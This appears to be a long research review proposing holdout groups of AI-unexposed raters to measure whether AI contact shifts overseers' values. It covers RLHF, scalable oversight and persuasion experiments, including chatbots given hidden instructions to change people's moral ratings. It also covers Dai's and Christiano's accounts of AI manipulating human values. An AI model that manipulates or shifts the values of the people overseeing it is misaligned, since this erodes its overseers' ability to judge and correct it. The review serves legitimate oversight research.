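# Unexposed Holdout Groups as a Baseline for Detecting Value Drift in AI Overseers

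## AI overseers, changing values and comparison groups

An AI overseer is a person whose judgments are used to train, evaluate or approve an AI system. Companies that build chatbots depend on overseers because no formula determines what counts as a helpful answer or an acceptable risk. The work puts overseers in daily contact with AI, which may change what they consider good or acceptable. If it does, people will be checking AI systems against a standard that those systems helped to change. The AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, collects posts on related concerns under the tag *Human-AI Safety*.

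One way to find out would be to keep some judges away from AI for a long time and compare their judgments with those of people who work with it every day. People have occasionally suggested something similar, mostly on internet forums, but nobody seems to have published a full design, and no organisation appears to run such a group.

### What overseers do

Many overseers are raters, who read two or more answers to the same question and pick the best one, rank them, or score each one. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes how these selections, rankings and ratings become structured signals of preference that developers use to adjust the model. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards a model for producing the sort of answer that people preferred. Raters don't have to write down rules. Training fits the model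 to whatever patterns lie behind their thousands of choices, including patterns they couldn't put into words.

Other overseers allow or refuse actions by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. An agent may stop for approval before it sends a payment or deletes a folder, for example. A much smaller number of people write the rules, such as which requests a model should refuse or how it should weigh honesty against kindness. When one rater's values change, the other raters' votes dilute the effect, unless all the raters are changing in the same direction. There is much less dilution when a rule-writer changes their mind.

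### Judging work that one person cannot check

Few people can tell whether a long computer program contains a hidden flaw, though anyone can tell whether an apology to a customer sounds sincere. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives another example of work that is hard to check, an AI-written statement meant to summarize the opinions of 1,000 citizens. A reviewer can hardly know whether the model invented some of those opinions without reading them all. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems to do work that is "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee".

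Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described it as using limited human oversight effectively in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. People lack time under the first definition and ability under the second, and the usual proposal for both is to let AI help with the checking. *LLM Wardens* (2026) mentions two ways to do this. Two powerful models can argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, or developers can train one model to criticise another's output, such as its code. People can also split a task into pieces small enough for a human to check. There is early evidence that AI help works. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports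 that Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that data labellers discovered more flaws in text summaries when AI models assisted them.

Pairing human judges with AI does not always work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments with human judges who could see the output of an AI system that was right most of the time. In one experiment, GPT-4 guided some participants through checking its own claims. The paper concludes that giving such judges meaningful help is far from trivial. *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with AI agents inside companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people combined with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. It adds that compulsory human review can create false assurance when the reviewers cannot do the checking.

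All of that concerns the overseer's accuracy in spotting errors. A change in her values is a separate problem that could arise even if the AI's help worked perfectly. An overseer who relies on AI critiques spends her working day reading a model's arguments about what is good and bad in an answer. This is a form of exposure, which means contact with AI outputs, whether by using AI, reading text it produced, or dealing with people it has influenced.

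It is unclear how much exposure of this kind overseers already get. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory (a company building the most advanced models) using scalable oversight protocols in production. But overseers can be exposed without formal protocols. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that people who label training data may hand the work to AI models, or may label differently because they use AI themselves.

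### From overseer to model and back

In an invented example, a rater judges the answers of an assistant for people with dementia. One user asks where her husband is, though he died six years ago. In January the rater marks down every answer that says he is at the shops, because she thinks lying to a confused person is plainly wrong. All day she also reads AI-written critiques of the answers, and many defend the comforting lie on the grounds that the truth would bring fresh grief each time, the user will not remember it, and nobody gains. Each argument is reasonable enough on its own. By October the rater marks the lie up and finds the honest answer cruel. Developers train the next model on her ratings and those of colleagues who read the same critiques. That model produces the lie more readily, and it also writes the critiques that next year's raters will read.

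The rater has undergone value drift, a lasting change in what a person judges good, acceptable or important. The change may be for better or worse. A nurse might reach the same view after years on a ward and be right. Corruption is value drift that came about in a way that gives reason to distrust the result. The rater's October ratings would look the same whether she learned new facts about dementia from the critiques or gave way because she had met the same conclusion four hundred times. The second would be corruption, even if the conclusion happened to be correct.

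This loop doesn't require a model that aims to manipulate anyone. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) describes an everyday example in which customers keep giving a thumbs-up to over-apologetic replies, developers train on the votes, and the chatbot starts apologizing where it helps nobody. Only the model changes in that example, but people can change too. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "individual feedback loop" for cases where a decision based on a model changes a person's characteristics, which then enter the next round of training.

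Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, reproduced most of this loop in a laboratory. Fifty people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and classified each array as more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" about 53% of the time. A neural network trained on those answers amplified this bias, classifying 65% of new arrays as more sad. New participants then did the task, and on each trial they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could revise their own. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that array, went from about 50% "more sad" at baseline to 61% in the last block of trials. When the researchers replaced the network with people, they found no such learned bias.

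The experiment did not go on to train a second network on the newly biased participants. It used face arrays, which have a correct classification in a way that the dementia question does not, so separate evidence is needed to show how far AI influence moves moral judgments. Glickman and Sharot also found, in a task with moving dots, that an accurate algorithm made people's independent estimates more accurate. A neutral word for the change is useful because AI influence can improve judgment as well as worsen it.

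### Why the rater cannot tell by looking inward

If the rater asked herself every evening whether AI had changed her values, she would have to judge by the values she held that evening. By October, telling the comforting lie feels to her like what kindness requires, not like an opinion she took from outside, and her January view feels like inexperience. She could give the same sincere report whether good reasons had persuaded her or repetition had worn her down.

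Experiments suggest that people are poor at noticing such influence even over a single session. In the moving-dots task, participants believed that the accurate algorithm had affected them more than the biased one, although both had affected them equally. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which people wrote about public controversies with slanted autocomplete suggestions. Their stated attitudes moved towards the slant, and most of them noticed neither the bias nor its influence. Science News reported in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that roughly three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

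People can lose track of their moral opinions even when no AI is involved. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 passers-by in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. They then used a glued slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two statements without changing the ratings, and asked the participants to read out and explain their answers. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. Participants noticed more reversals when their opinions were strong, but they still missed nearly a third where their ratings were at the very ends of the scale. The study doesn't show lasting drift, but it does show that people's own accounts of their values can be a poor check on whether those values have changed.

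Warning people about an AI's influence may partly help. In the autocomplete experiments, warnings about the assistant's bias, given before or after the writing task, did not reduce its influence. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning cut the change in attitudes and beliefs by about 46% across two experiments, which still leaves more than half of the effect in people who had been warned.

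### Why before and after are not enough

The rater's employer could avoid relying on her memory by storing her January ratings and having her rate the same answers again in October. A difference would show that her judgments had changed, but not why.

Some of the difference would be noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs over three to five sessions within about two weeks. Although nobody was trying to influence them, the 404 participants in the analysis changed their answer to an identical pair between 6% and 20% of the time on average, more often where the choice involved many trade-offs. Purely random reversals tend to cancel out over many raters and questions.

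Changes in society do not cancel out, because they shift everyone in the same direction. Support for same-sex marriage among American adults rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, according to Gallup (2026), and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that period. By May 2026 support had fallen to 65%. AI use spread quickly in those years, but one cannot tell from the poll whether the two are related. In the same survey, Gallup found that moral acceptance of five of the 20 behaviours covered, including gambling and birth control, had dropped by six to nine points in a single year. A company that tested its raters at the start and end of that year could easily have mistaken a national shift for an effect of its own model.

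Evaluators of public programmes have faced this problem for decades. The World Bank's *Impact evaluation in practice*, a manual on measuring what such programmes achieve, illustrates it with farmers who harvest 1,000 kilograms of rice per hectare, receive small loans for fertiliser, and harvest 1,100 kilograms a year later. The loans added 100 kilograms only if the farmers would otherwise have harvested 1,000 again. If the second year brought a drought, they would have harvested less without the loans, so the loans added more than 100; if the weather improved, the loans added less. Likewise, if the rater's October ratings match her January ratings exactly, AI may have had no effect on her, or it may have made her more accepting of the comforting lie while a public scandal about deceived patients offset that change.

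The employer needs to know how she would have rated in October if she had spent the same ten months without AI. Evaluators call this the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same person over the same period without the thing whose effect they want to measure. Nobody can observe it. The World Bank manual calls the earlier measurement a "counterfeit" counterfactual because it uses the past to stand in for what would have happened.

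### Letting other people stand in

The standard answer is a comparison group, other people who stand in for the rater as she would have been after the same year without AI. No one person can match her exactly, but two sufficiently large groups can be alike on average, which is enough for many purposes. The World Bank manual sets three conditions. The groups must have the same average characteristics at the start, they must be such that they would react to the programme in the same way if they received it, and no other influence may affect only one of them during the study.

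Volunteers who already avoid AI would probably fail the first condition. They may differ from enthusiastic users in age, occupation and outlook, and quite possibly in the values under study. Comparing people who chose a programme with people who declined it is the second counterfeit in the manual. Assigning people at random removes the choice. According to the glossary of the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), evaluators often call random assignment the "gold standard" because it makes large enough groups equivalent even in characteristics that nobody thought to measure.

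The judges exposed to the AI and those without it rate the same answers in January and again in October. The scandal, the elections and general shifts in opinion reach both groups. If the judges without AI also come to rate the comforting lie more favorably, something in the wider world probably explains much of the change. If only the exposed judges do, that suggests the AI is responsible, and the difference between the two groups' changes is a first measure of its influence. This measures only drift, and whether the drift is corruption depends on how it came about.

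A holdout group is a comparison group that researchers keep from a change for months or years, so that slow effects have time to appear. Technology platforms do this with some of their users when they alter a product. (The "held-out test set" of machine learning is a different thing, consisting of data rather than people.) For AI overseers, the holdout would be judges without exposure, and the definition of exposure makes this hard to achieve. A judge who never opens a chatbot may still read a newspaper article that a chatbot drafted, or have lunch every day with the rater from the dementia project. Evaluators call this spillover, meaning that the treatment affects people who were supposed to go without it. If spillover moves the unexposed judges in the same direction as the exposed ones, the comparison understates AI's influence.

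## Proposals to keep some people apart from AI

Most people who have proposed keeping humans away from AI wanted to protect human values, and few wanted to measure how far those values had moved. Some of their proposals resemble a holdout group because they also involve people living without AI, or at least without AI that tries to influence them. However, a group that serves one of these aims well can be nearly useless for the other.

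### Shelter, authority and measurement

Suppose the company behind the dementia assistant moves twenty people to a house in the countryside with no internet connection. Its purpose might be shelter, protecting them for their own sake from machines that could talk them out of their beliefs. It might be authority, if the company thinks their judgment is still sound and wants them to decide whether the assistant may tell a widow that her husband is at the shops. Or it might only be measurement, comparing their ratings with those of the company's ordinary raters.

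A group kept apart from AI for its own protection can include anyone who wants or needs that protection, and its members need not be representative. A group meant to hold authority should consist of people whose judgment others have reason to trust, perhaps including some nurses, and the public would have to accept how the company chose them. For a group used for measurement, the company should choose members at random from its ordinary raters. Unusually wise people would be a bad choice because they would differ from the other raters even before any exposure to AI.

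The house would also spoil a measurement because its residents would be cut off from their families, the news and their usual work as well as from AI. If they rated differently after a year, the company could not tell whether the cause was the absence of AI or a year in the countryside. Holdout judges should live as much like the exposed judges as possible, apart from the AI, but this lets more AI influence reach them than a good shelter would.

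Leaks also do different kinds of damage. If a persuasive AI-written essay reaches one resident of a shelter, the shelter has failed that person but still protects the rest. Where the residents have authority, one convert may swing a close vote, so anyone who cares about the result has a reason to send the essay. One changed rater among hundreds of holdout judges hardly affects the comparison. But if the essay reaches all of them, the comparison may show almost no difference, which the company could easily mistake for evidence that its overseers' values haven't drifted. A holdout judge can be wrong about the comforting lie without harming the comparison, as long as nobody acts on her rating.

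### Wei Dai's two problems

In 2018, the cryptographer Wei Dai described two ways AI could corrupt human values, one of which requires no bad intentions. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and people can craft adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a system that otherwise works well. Dai sees no reason to assume that human value judgments are any more robust. An AI that sincerely serves its user could give him power or new technology faster than his moral views can adjust, or offer him pleasures he cannot resist, like a much stronger version of social media. If he asks for help working out what he really wants, the search for an answer he likes may find whatever best exploits the flaws in his judgment. It might also produce a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai accepts that new technology would cause some of these problems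 without AI, but he expects AI to cause them faster than people learn to handle them.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) make a related argument in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. They hold that AI can wear down people's agency, their capacity to set and pursue their own goals, even when it does what they intend.

The other problem Dai raises is deliberate manipulation. Once many people have powerful AI systems, some will use them to shift other people's values to their own advantage. He thinks attackers have the easier job, because they can check whether the target now holds the desired view. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and it is unclear how anyone would do that. One defence is to cut off all outside contact, including contact with other people, since any of them might be repeating what an AI had told them. Dai mentions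 this idea only in passing and says it would badly harm a person's moral development.

Dai's worry about human mouthpieces is the spillover problem in a different setting. But the asymmetry he describes helps anyone who only wants to measure change. A company can apply the attacker's easy test to its own raters by checking whether their answers have changed, and a holdout group would indicate how much those answers would have changed without exposure to AI. This doesn't make it easier to tell manipulation from honest persuasion, which Dai thinks is hard.

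One researcher disputed Dai's comparison with machine learning, replying that people can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they know, so they should be able to notice when they face the equivalent of an adversarial example. Dai answered that explicit reasoning can fail too, and that cults and Nazism suggest even human manipulators can get past it. The experiments with slanted autocomplete and reversed survey statements give his answer some support, but they tested attention at least as much as careful reasoning.

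### Giving protected people the last word

Dai and others have discussed having AI learn from idealized humans, whom one researcher describes as people in a safe, familiar environment with all their basic needs met. These people would be largely imaginary, and the AI would normally learn from real people, whose preferences are usually a good guide to what the idealized people would want. If real people faced situations that were new to everyone and began to contradict each other, the AI would set their answers aside and infer what the idealized people would have said. Researchers disagree about whether people protected in this way would judge unfamiliar situations well.

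A more basic problem with using idealized humans as a baseline for measuring drift is that they are imaginary, so nobody can ask them to rate an answer. An AI has to estimate what they would say, so the check on AI's influence would itself come from an AI.

In a more practical version, a participant in the same discussion hoped to train real AI supervisors until they no longer had the weaknesses that Dai describes, so that the AI would pick up their careful ways of thinking. Dai objected that being gatekeepers to a very powerful technology could itself corrupt these supervisors, and he thought it would be hard to devise training that reliably prevented this.

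Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, pointed out another limit. In the training scheme he was working on, supervisors teach the system how to reason, and the finished system then acts on what its users want. Highly trained supervisors may teach it better, but they cannot stand in for the users, whose values AI may still be changing.

Dai's objection about power would not apply to holdout judges who decide nothing. But the judges would gain some power if the company promised to retrain its model whenever the two groups diverged. Anyone who wanted to avoid the expense of retraining would then have a motive to influence the judges.

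### Separating deliberation from competition

Christiano made a broader proposal in 2021, which he calls decoupling deliberation from competition. Deliberation is thinking about what we want, learning from each other and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Competition favours whatever ideas spread best, and Christiano fears that AI will speed it up until it derails deliberation. People could agree to stop competing while they think, but he considers this a lot to ask, since they would have to halt much economic development as well as war. Instead, trustworthy AI systems could compete on their owners' behalf and keep them safe while they deliberate. Once the owners had worked out what they wanted, they would tell the systems how to use any influence the systems had gained.

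The proposal shelters a set of people and eventually lets them decide what happens. It does not keep them away from AI, because their safety depends on AI systems throughout, so they could not serve as unexposed judges.

Christiano admits that persuasion fits the scheme badly. People need to talk to learn from each other, but those conversations also let them manipulate each other. One partial remedy he lists is for groups to split up and deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time. They might then find it hard to come back together, because either group could have become an adversary while they were apart. He had imagined deliberation lasting ten years or more, possibly a generation, but later said this might not be realistic.

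Christiano also worries about what happens to people once competition no longer tests their ideas. At present, a community with bad habits of reasoning tends to lose out to people with more accurate views. Dai, who worries about this much more, suspects that today's standards of reasoning spread largely through conquest and the fear of it, and that without such pressure they would drift at random, like fashions in clothing. He guessed that humanity would lose more than half of the potential value of its future to bad deliberation. Christiano guessed that it would lose about 10% to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% to harder ones. Neither had data to settle the matter, and Christiano said he saw little empirical support for permanent decline.

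If Dai is right about drift, measurement is affected too, because a single community living apart would develop fashions of its own, which a company could mistake for the effect of having no AI. Several hundred holdout judges scattered among ordinary neighbours would be less likely to drift together, but many of those neighbours would be using AI.

### Information bubbles and filters

In another exchange, Dai and Christiano argued about whether people could stay in touch with the world and still be safe from AI persuasion. Dai asked how anyone could avoid manipulative material except by retreating into an information bubble that included only trusted people and AI systems. Christiano imagined a less drastic approach in which people would ignore random messages from strangers. Automated systems would look at most other messages first and report their intended effects, and senders would often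 have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm.

Dai had trouble seeing how the screening could work. An attacker could instruct an AI to talk with someone for months or years to convert him to a particular moral theory, and every message could pass for ordinary moral conversation. Dai considered a filter that models what he would naturally say if nobody had compromised him and flags anything unusual. But he also changes his mind naturally, by thinking and by talking to other people, so the model would have to predict those changes too. His own AI might then advise him not to voice an unexpected opinion because other people's filters could block him for it, and moral progress would depend on which opinions the filters let through.

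Christiano replied that a filter should examine a message's likely effect instead of guessing whether its sender is compromised. He argued that a defender whose AI is as capable as the attacker's should be able to foresee the same effect. He also hoped that people would put off the hardest moral questions until the dangerous period was over. His argument about filters requires the two sides to have similar abilities, but a rater who reads critiques from a company's strongest model may have only a weaker model to screen them with.

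Dai's imagined filter compares a person with a prediction of that person. A holdout group would replace the prediction with living people, who can change their minds for unforeseen reasons. Suppose a new medical study shows that comforting lies make dementia patients calmer for weeks. The holdout judges can read the study and become more accepting of such lies, just as the exposed judges do. A filter built on a rater's opinions from before the study might treat her as compromised for agreeing with the study.

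### What people would value without AI

Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer, writes about value learning, a plan to build AI that finds out what people value and acts on it. Such an AI would influence the people it studies, so it could meet its goal partly by changing what they want. Dearnaley compares this to steering by a magnetic compass in a vehicle with its own strong magnetic field. He describes one possible fix, which is to aim the AI at what human values would be now if AI were not affecting them. This is close to the quantity that a holdout group is supposed to estimate.

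Dearnaley thinks that nobody could determine this baseline. The people in a world without AI don't exist, so they can't be surveyed, and advanced AI would soon change culture and technology so much that a present without it would be very hard to reconstruct. The baseline also depends on why the imagined world has no AI. A humanity that had banned AI would be more cautious than ours, and its values would differ for that reason alone. The imagined world could instead have AI that carefully tries not to influence anybody, but Dearnaley believes this is impossible in practice, since any AI that does something significant will affect people, and "no influence" could be defined in many ways. He notes that even chess programs have changed how people play chess and what they think of it.

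Some of these reasons are weaker when the baseline is a group of living people. A company can survey its holdout judges every year, and it does not have to invent a reason why their world has no AI, because they live in ours. But this also means that their answers would not show what people would value in a world without AI. AI can still affect them indirectly, just as a chess player who has never opened a chess program still faces opponents who trained with one.

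Dearnaley's baseline would also have to be much more accurate than one used only for measurement. It would help set the goal of an AI far more capable than people, perhaps permanently, so a small error might matter enormously. An employer checking whether its raters' values have shifted this year can make do with a rough answer.

Dearnaley considers using values fixed at a date before such AI existed, or simulated histories, but does not propose a living comparison group. To simulate the histories, an AI would start from the period just before its own kind appeared, make many small random changes, and predict how society would develop in each case. It would drop the histories that ended in disaster and steer our society towards one that people in the remaining histories would, on average, think well of. Since these histories all include advanced AI, they could show which changes in values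 were accidents of our own history, but not which ones AI caused. Dearnaley also notes that if every simulated society followed the same rule, the societies would converge and stop providing independent opinions. Holdout judges would lose their independence in the same way if they took their opinions from the exposed majority.

### Monitoring without an unexposed group

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that drift from an authorized goal over long chains of tasks. An agent's internal record may not be enough to certify that it is still pursuing the right goal, so certification needs a reference from outside the agent. The paper argues that when AI serves human purposes, people must authorize and revise the standards, even if machines do the routine checking. But if those people's standards are also moving, the same reasoning applies to them, and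 a rater's own stored ratings are not enough to serve as the reference.

Other researchers want to monitor what AI does to people over time. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study from the American research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose ways to measure who makes decisions. They use decisive coalitions, which are sets of members who can settle a matter if they agree. In a committee of five that votes by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems take two of the five seats, only one of the ten is all human. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking over the years how many humans these coalitions contain and how far AI systems control which options reach the humans.

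These measures would not detect a change in values. Three people could keep their seats and see every option while AI-written briefings changed what they considered acceptable. Moon and Boudreaux also advise organisations to check whether they could return decisions to humans if necessary, which would mean maintaining human expertise. An organisation might do this by keeping some staff who work without AI. Those staff could also serve as a comparison group, although the recommendation is about restoring human control.

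In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks AI handles. He says he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making. Override rates are easy to collect, but changes in them are hard to interpret. The dementia rater might reject many of the assistant's answers in January and few in October, either because the assistant has improved or because she now shares its view of comforting lies. Unexposed judges could help by rating the October answers too. If they rejected many, improvement alone would not explain the drop in her rejections well.

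Boudreaux also says that he sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he would otherwise tend to accept whatever it gave him. This may protect an opinion from the next answer, but it cannot remove the influence of earlier ones. Answering first did not protect the participants in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment.

*Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviewed 86 articles and reports on how generative AI might harm the information people rely on. Only nine claimed to measure an impact, and all nine used one-off laboratory experiments on limited topics. Two others suggested ways to measure effects on society as a whole, such as tracking trust over time or studying what happens after a sudden policy change.

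Lai and colleagues list the choice of baseline, meaning the situation before the change, among four questions that any serious study has to answer. They ask separately how a study will account for other influences. They do not suggest using unexposed people for this. Sometimes they would want more than one baseline. To learn whether AI-written papers are eroding trust in science, for example, they would want earlier rejection and retraction rates and repeated surveys of public opinion.

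Lai and colleagues also point out that researchers need to recognise AI-generated material, but the accuracy of detection methods is still disputed, and people can fake, remove or ignore the watermarks meant to identify it. An organiser who cannot tell which articles an AI wrote cannot keep them away from the holdout judges. The paper's authors expect clearer results from controlled settings, such as a hospital that records its use of AI, than from sprawling ones, such as a democracy. A team of raters is closer to the hospital, because their employer can log every AI critique they read at work, though not what they read at home.

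None of these writers specifies how to recruit unexposed judges, how much contact with AI would disqualify them, what they would rate, or how long the group would have to last. No design published elsewhere seems to specify these details either.

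## How far AI use changes people's moral judgments

Keeping judges away from AI for years would waste money if AI didn't change what people consider right and wrong, or if every change wore off overnight. Experiments published in 2026 leave little doubt that a few minutes with a chatbot can change people's moral and political judgments. How long the changes last is much less certain, especially when nobody has instructed the chatbot to persuade.

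*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites earlier research in which a model's advice on moral dilemmas shifted people's later judgments towards the model's position. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 meta-analysis that found early AI systems no more persuasive than people on average.

### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

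In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, or a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly. They rated how immoral the behaviour was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated it again.

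In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the behaviour and followed hidden instructions. If the participant's first rating was above 5, it brought up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the person or the chance to put things right, to make the rating more lenient. If the first rating was below 5, it stressed harm and neglected duties to make the rating stricter. A rating of exactly 5 could go either way. In the other four rounds, participants rated the behaviour in the same way but chatted about something harmless in between, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight behaviours again. Their average ratings were as follows:

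| What the chatbot did | First rating | Straight after | 14–16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatted about something else (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The second row includes fewer people because many never gave a rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence, but these similar scores are only indirect evidence of that. They call the effects large, but their abstract and main text give different figures for the largest effect (2.07 and 2.27 standard deviations), so the raw ratings are a safer guide.

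Some of the change after two weeks may come from regression to the mean instead of the chatbot. Someone who gives the teacher an 8 today may usually think of him as a 7, and would probably give a lower rating next time even without talking to the chatbot. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, the same directions in which regression to the mean would move them. In the neutral rounds, high and low ratings were averaged together, so these chance movements largely cancelled out and the average looked stable.

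Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the neutral rounds according to the first rating. Over five minutes, neither half moved significantly, so the immediate effect of the persuasive chatbot looks real. By the follow-up two weeks later, the neutral ratings that had started above 5 had also fallen significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about where they were. The researchers take that stability as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the difference between the two sets of ratings had shrunk. The supplement compares the first rating with the second, and the second with the third, but gives no matched comparison of the first with the third, which would show how much of the chatbot's effect was left.

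It is also doubtful that the experiment measured moral values in general. Participants judged the same eight behaviours each time, so a lower rating for the teacher might reflect only a new opinion about that teacher. They also rated how much punishment each person deserved. Arguments for leniency never changed those ratings significantly, and arguments for strictness did so only at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues point out that their instructions to the chatbot concerned immorality, not punishment, and that people may judge the two separately.

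### A chatbot that gave no recommendation

Rahman and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary assistance. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from people seeking advice online, such as whether to accept a better job in another city when a partner likes the current city. In each dilemma, the person's own interests conflicted with obligations to others. After each one, participants wrote their advice and completed part of a questionnaire about their own values. They worked without AI on the first and third dilemmas.

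150 participants discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending an action or advocating any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma.

The questionnaire asks people how much they resemble various short portraits, on a scale from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues sorted the answers into four groups of values, which are openness to change (O), self-enhancement, such as achievement and power (E), conservation, such as security and tradition (C), and self-transcendence, or concern for others (T). They then calculated how far each person put personal values ahead of social ones:

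Personal focus = (4O + 3E) / 7 − (5C + 5T) / 10

The letters stand for average scores, and the weights reflect how many questions each group contains. A score of zero means the person gives both sides equal weight. The effect of chatting is the change in a chat group's score minus the change in the readers' score.

All the groups started with a slightly more social than personal focus. After the second dilemma, personal focus had risen more among the people who chatted than among the readers. The difference was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Most of this difference came from higher scores for self-enhancement, while raw scores for concern for others hardly fell. After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the differences ranged from −0.06 to +0.08, and none was statistically significant.

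The result is good evidence that most of the shift was brief, but a small effect could have lasted. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two chatbots only if it was about 0.37 points or more, and its comparisons with the readers were probably about as imprecise. At the end, people who had chatted had come to vary less than the readers in how strongly they favoured some values over others, though they hadn't come to favour the same ones. An employer that compared only its raters' average scores would miss this kind of change.

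The readers had also been exposed to AI, because they had read AI text. Their personal focus rose a little at every stage. Between the second and third dilemmas it rose by 0.11 points, while the chat groups fell back by 0.20 to 0.27, so both changes narrowed the difference. The readers may have changed because of the AI text or because they had spent half an hour thinking about other people's dilemmas. A group with no AI exposure would have helped to show which. Chatting also took several minutes longer than reading, so extra time to think could explain part of the chatbots' effect.

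How people felt about the chatbots did not significantly predict how much their values changed, so an employer could not rely on asking raters how much they like the AI to identify those most affected.

### Why one effect seemed to last

The length of the follow-up cannot explain the different results, since the lasting change appeared in the experiment that waited two weeks and the temporary one disappeared within minutes. The chatbots' instructions may explain some of the difference. A person who hears that the teacher was under great pressure can remember that reason two weeks later and give the same lenient rating. The models that Rahman and colleagues used raised considerations without reaching a conclusion that people could remember.

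The choice of questions probably matters at least as much. Teng and colleagues asked again about the same behaviours but not about new ones, so they could not tell whether leniency towards the teacher had spread to other cases. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questionnaire items, but never asked whether participants still agreed with the advice they had written after the chat. The same person could show both results, keeping a particular conclusion from a conversation while her general priorities return to normal.

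According to Rahman and colleagues, a person's broad ranking of values usually changes slowly over years, but a situation can briefly make some of those values more prominent. General values can sometimes change quickly, though. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Arieli, Grant and Sagiv in which a single 30-minute exercise, designed to make people care more about others, still had detectable effects four weeks later.

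The two experiments don't rule out either explanation, because they used different instructions, questions, populations and AI models. A better test would randomly assign people to a persuasive or a neutral chatbot, then ask everyone about old and new cases two weeks later.

The situation of the rater who works on the dementia assistant falls between those in the two experiments. Nobody has instructed the AI to change her values, but many of its critiques take a side. She faces nearly the same question about comforting lies every week, so even if her judgment changed only on that question, hundreds of her ratings would be affected. To find out whether the change extended to other questions, her employer would have to test her on unfamiliar cases, such as whether a doctor may hide a bad diagnosis from a frightened patient.

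### What is left after several months

Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for much longer, although they studied political opinions instead of moral values. In three of their experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 and then discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included members of the public, champion debaters and professional canvassers, and AI moved opinions further than any of these groups. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI.

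Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again. Among them, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had registered plans in advance for their main experiments but not for this follow-up, so it deserves a little less confidence.

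In another experiment, AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than canvassers did, and 21 pence more than a control group gave. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new bonus and could no longer detect an effect.

Teng and colleagues suggest that AI's influence may last longer than other people's, because earlier research found that conformity to others' opinions fades within about three days. Hackenburg and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing AI and human persuaders on the same issues. AI persuaders retained 14% of their initial effect and human persuaders retained 5%, so AI's influence faded no faster than people's, but most of it still disappeared.

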